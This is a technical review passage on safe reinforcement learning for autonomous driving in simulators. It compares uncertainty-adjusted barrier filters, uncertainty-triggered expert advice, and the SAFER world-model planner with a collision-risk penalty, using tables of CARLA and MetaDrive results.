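A fixed threshold also treats a slightly unfamiliar situation like a completely strange one. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead adjust a barrier-function filter continuously according to uncertainty. When uncertainty is low, the filter lets the margin h shrink faster than the usual rule allows. It becomes stricter than usual above the 95th percentile of uncertainty and tightens twice as fast above the 97.5th.

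At simulated intersections without traffic lights, 4.5% of runs with the new method ended in a collision or another violation, compared with 21.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 11.5% for the competing method that crossed successfully most often. For left turns in dense traffic, the rates were 7.9% for the new method and 35.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The car also drove more slowly with the new method, at 7.3 m/s instead of 8.5 m/s in the first test.

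The adjustment weakens the formal guarantee, because the filter is looser than the standard rule most of the time. At the edge of the safe set, where h is zero, any loosening lets the car leave the set. Li and colleagues include a distance buffer in h, so the car can leave the set without crashing. But its safety then depends on the ensemble being right when its members agree.

### Asking an expert for advice

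An agent that recognises an unfamiliar situation during training could let somebody else drive and learn from what happens. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent, built for intersections without traffic lights in the driving simulator CARLA. The agent uses a camera and a laser scanner and controls only the acceleration, while a separate program steers.

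The agent predicts a distribution of total rewards for each action and requests advice in two situations. One is when its networks' predictions for the state differ widely, which suggests epistemic uncertainty. The other is when the worst outcomes of its chosen action vary widely, as at an intersection where approaching traffic is hidden. The threshold in both cases is a chosen percentile of recent values, so it adapts as the agent learns.

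The expert is CARLA's own rule-based traffic controller, which knows the exact position of every vehicle. In the best version, the agent follows the expert for five steps and then acts on its own for five. It learns from both its own actions and the expert's but gives no extra reward for the expert's actions, so it can still become better than the expert. The table gives the share of successful runs at three intersections that the agent hadn't seen in training.

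| Training | Success, traffic density 0.75 | Success, traffic density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Advice for one step at a time | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Advice for five steps at a time | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Same, with advice in up to 25% of training | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Same, with advice in up to 75% of training | 0.64 | 0.47 |

In the second and third rows, the agent can receive advice in up to half of the training steps. A single step of advice doesn't seem to help, perhaps because the agent never sees a complete manoeuvre. Too much advice does harm because the agent gets little practice of its own.

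The gains are about as large as the variation between runs, with standard deviations of roughly 0.05, and each version had only three training runs. Abouelazm and colleagues present the method as safer exploration, but they measure how well the agent drives after training and don't report how many crashes the advice prevented during training. Even the best agent failed in 39% of runs in the densest traffic.

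### Learning from other drivers' failures

The expert in that study shows the agent what to do in a difficult situation, but an agent that always gets help in time won't see what happens without it. SAFER, the system for which Qu and colleagues proved their version of the optimiser's curse, learns from both expert guidance and failures. Other drivers fail in a simulator, and an expert labels every state they pass through.

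The expert for CARLA is Roach, an existing driving agent. The weaker drivers are 13 versions of a similar agent, saved at different stages of its training, and the program sometimes adds random errors to their steering and acceleration. In a third set of runs, the expert drives while a script makes it either keep braking when it should set off or keep pressing the accelerator when it should brake. The late-braking script starts only if the expert could still stop afterwards, so every late-braking mistake begins in a state with a safe way out.

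| Driver | Simulated driving | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 278 hours | 1,669 |
| Weaker drivers with random errors | 279 hours | 28,629 |
| Expert with random errors and scripted mistakes | 56 hours | 268 |

At every step, the program records what happened, what the expert would have done, and how much reward the expert would expect from there. The recorded outcome shows where a mistake leads, and the expert's action shows how to recover from it. A policy trained only on good driving would never learn this, because its training data wouldn't include the states that follow a mistake. The expert's labels aren't perfect, since the expert has a collision about every ten minutes, compared with about every 35 seconds for the weaker drivers.

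### Planning with a price on collisions

SAFER's world model takes a candidate sequence of actions and the last 1.6 seconds of observations, and predicts the next 1.6 seconds in 16 steps. It estimates the reward at each step, the expert's value for the final state, and the probability that a collision has happened by each step. Qu and colleagues call the last output the risk head.

Drivers brake hard in dangerous situations, so hard braking is correlated with collisions in the data. A risk head trained as a simple classifier could easily learn, wrongly, that braking raises the risk of a collision. To prevent this, the program copies each action sequence during training, adds more braking to the copy, and penalises the risk head if it predicts a higher risk for the copy than for the original.

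The planner scores each candidate by

J = predicted return − 50ρ̄

where the return includes the value of the final state and ρ̄ is the average, over the 16 steps, of the predicted probability that a collision has happened. A certain collision in the first step costs 50 points, about as much as the whole return of a good plan. One that is certain only from step 13 onwards costs 12.5.

The search works much like the one on Bakshi and Bose's robots. Every 0.1 seconds, the planner scores 135 candidate plans, then another 135 around the 16 best. The candidates always include the plan from a policy that imitates the expert. One decision takes about 22 milliseconds on a single graphics processor.

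This penalty lowers a risky plan's score but doesn't limit how much risk the plan can carry. Suppose a plan has a predicted return of 52 and a 10% chance of a collision throughout the second half. Its penalty is 2.5, so it scores 49.5 and still beats a risk-free plan with a return of 48. A barrier-function filter would reject any plan that breaks the filter's safety condition, whatever its return. The planner also averages its five value estimates and ignores how much they differ, so nothing stops it from choosing a plan that the model scores too highly because the data don't cover it.

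Online refinement is meant to reduce such errors. SAFER drives for another 28 simulated hours with its own planner and updates its predictions of motion, reward and risk from what happens. The imitation policy and the expert's values stay fixed, because no expert labels the new data. Half the data in each update comes from the original dataset, so that the model doesn't forget it.

### What each part contributed

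Qu and colleagues tested every version on 76 CARLA routes, with three traffic patterns on each. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for infractions. For example, each collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and each collision with a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5.

| Version | Driving score | Route completion | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km |
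|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy only | 0.65 | 0.92 | 27.9 | 19.5 |
| Planner without risk penalty | 0.62 | 0.97 | 31.7 | 20.6 |
| Planner with risk penalty | 0.70 | 0.98 | 28.3 | 12.7 |
| Refined online, motion only | 0.72 | 0.96 | 22.7 | 14.7 |
| Refined online, with reward and risk | 0.77 | 0.97 | 20.6 | 8.8 |
| Retrained with extra pedestrian data | 0.80 | 0.95 | 16.0 | 5.5 |

Planning alone didn't significantly change the driving score. The car completed more of each route but ran more than four times as many red lights. The risk penalty and the full online refinement each significantly improved the score, while refining only the motion predictions did not. For the last version, the team staged more failures, including pedestrians who stepped into the car's path, and retrained the system. This significantly reduced infractions, but the car got stuck more often, and the rise in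 driving score was not significant.

Refinement didn't raise the driving score in the two towns where the car had never driven in training. The CARLA figures for each version also come from one trained system, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the team trained it again.

Qu and colleagues compare the last version with four existing methods. They trained these methods on the same data, including the extra failures, but without the expert's labels.

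| System | Driving score | Route completion | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 27.2 | 5.6 |
| TD3+BC | 0.63 | 0.84 | 27.9 | 8.4 |
| IQL | 0.73 | 0.88 | 19.3 | 4.2 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 17.1 | 1.1 |
| SAFER | 0.80 | 0.95 | 16.0 | 5.5 |

SAFER has the highest route completion, but DreamerV3, which trains a policy inside its own world model, does about as well overall and hits far fewer pedestrians. DreamerV3 used the part of the expert's network that processes observations, but not the expert's labels or any online refinement. Much of SAFER's performance may therefore come from the staged failures themselves.

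Published driving scores for the best camera-based systems are about 0.75. These scores aren't directly comparable with SAFER's, because SAFER receives a bird's-eye map that the simulator draws from its own records. The map reaches about 30 metres ahead and shows the road, the route, the traffic lights and the exact positions of vehicles and pedestrians. A real car would have to estimate all of this from its sensors.

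The second test used MetaDrive, a simulator that replayed traffic recorded by Waymo's cars. SAFER received distances and vehicle data instead of a map. In the safety-critical version, another car followed a path chosen to cause a collision.

| System | Reward, regular traffic | Crashes, regular traffic | Reward, safety-critical traffic | Crashes, safety-critical traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 46.3 | 19.4% | 39.4 | 44.3% |
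| CLIC | 43.5 | 15.1% | 39.3 | 26.2% |
| CurricuVLM | 52.3 | 16.0% | 48.9 | 25.1% |
| SAFER | **53.4** | 18.6% | **49.0** | 31.4% |

SAFER has the highest reward in the comparison, but its lead over CurricuVLM is within the variation between runs, and it crashes more often than CurricuVLM and CLIC. The reward mostly counts metres of progress, so a fast car can score well despite crashing. CurricuVLM and CLIC choose training scenarios that target the current policy's weaknesses, which may explain their lower crash rates.

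### The collisions that remain

Even the best version of SAFER collides about once every 4.5 kilometres in CARLA's dense traffic, and it completes only 62% of routes without a collision. In the 228 test drives, it had 68 collisions while moving, 47 with vehicles and 20 with pedestrians.

An earlier version of the risk head gave at least 95% of recorded collisions a probability above one half from one second before impact, and it raised no false alarms in 4,500 decisions on collision-free driving. But the final version's predictions passed one half before only 2 of SAFER's own 47 collisions with vehicles and 1 of its 20 with pedestrians.

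This is partly a selection effect. The planner avoids the plans that the risk head marks as dangerous, so the collisions that still happen are mostly ones that the risk head missed. A test on recorded collisions doesn't measure this effect. The world model also predicts pedestrians poorly. In an early test, it was right in 57% of cases where a pedestrian was about to enter or leave the area near the car's path, compared with 51% for repeating its reading of the current scene.

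### Who bears the failures

| Approach | Who fails during learning | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Certified return or invariant set | Nobody, if the assumptions hold | A safe start and correct limits on the dynamics |
| Fallback route | Nobody, if obstacles stand still | A known route that stays open |
| Ensemble with emergency braking | The learner, in a simulator | Disagreement wherever experience is missing |
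| Expert advice | The learner, in a simulator | An expert who can take over |
| SAFER's original data | Mostly weaker drivers, in a simulator | An expert who can label every state |
| SAFER's refinement | Its own planner, in a simulator | A simulator that resembles the road |

Only the first two approaches try to prevent every failure, and their assumptions fit a robot in an empty office much better than a car in traffic. The others let failures happen in a simulator, where the car learns how simulated drivers and pedestrians behave, but these may not behave like real ones. Since online refinement didn't help SAFER in unfamiliar simulated towns, it probably won't help much in a real city.

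A supervising expert could make real driving possible during training, but would have to sit in the car and intervene in time. Qu and colleagues suggest a proving ground with a safety driver, since their method needs only a driver who may make recoverable mistakes and an expert to label the states. This would work for learning how to recover. But the risk head was trained on more than 30,000 recorded collisions, and a safety driver who always intervenes in time would prevent any collisions. Those examples would still have to come from a simulator, or from crashes with dummies and soft targets.
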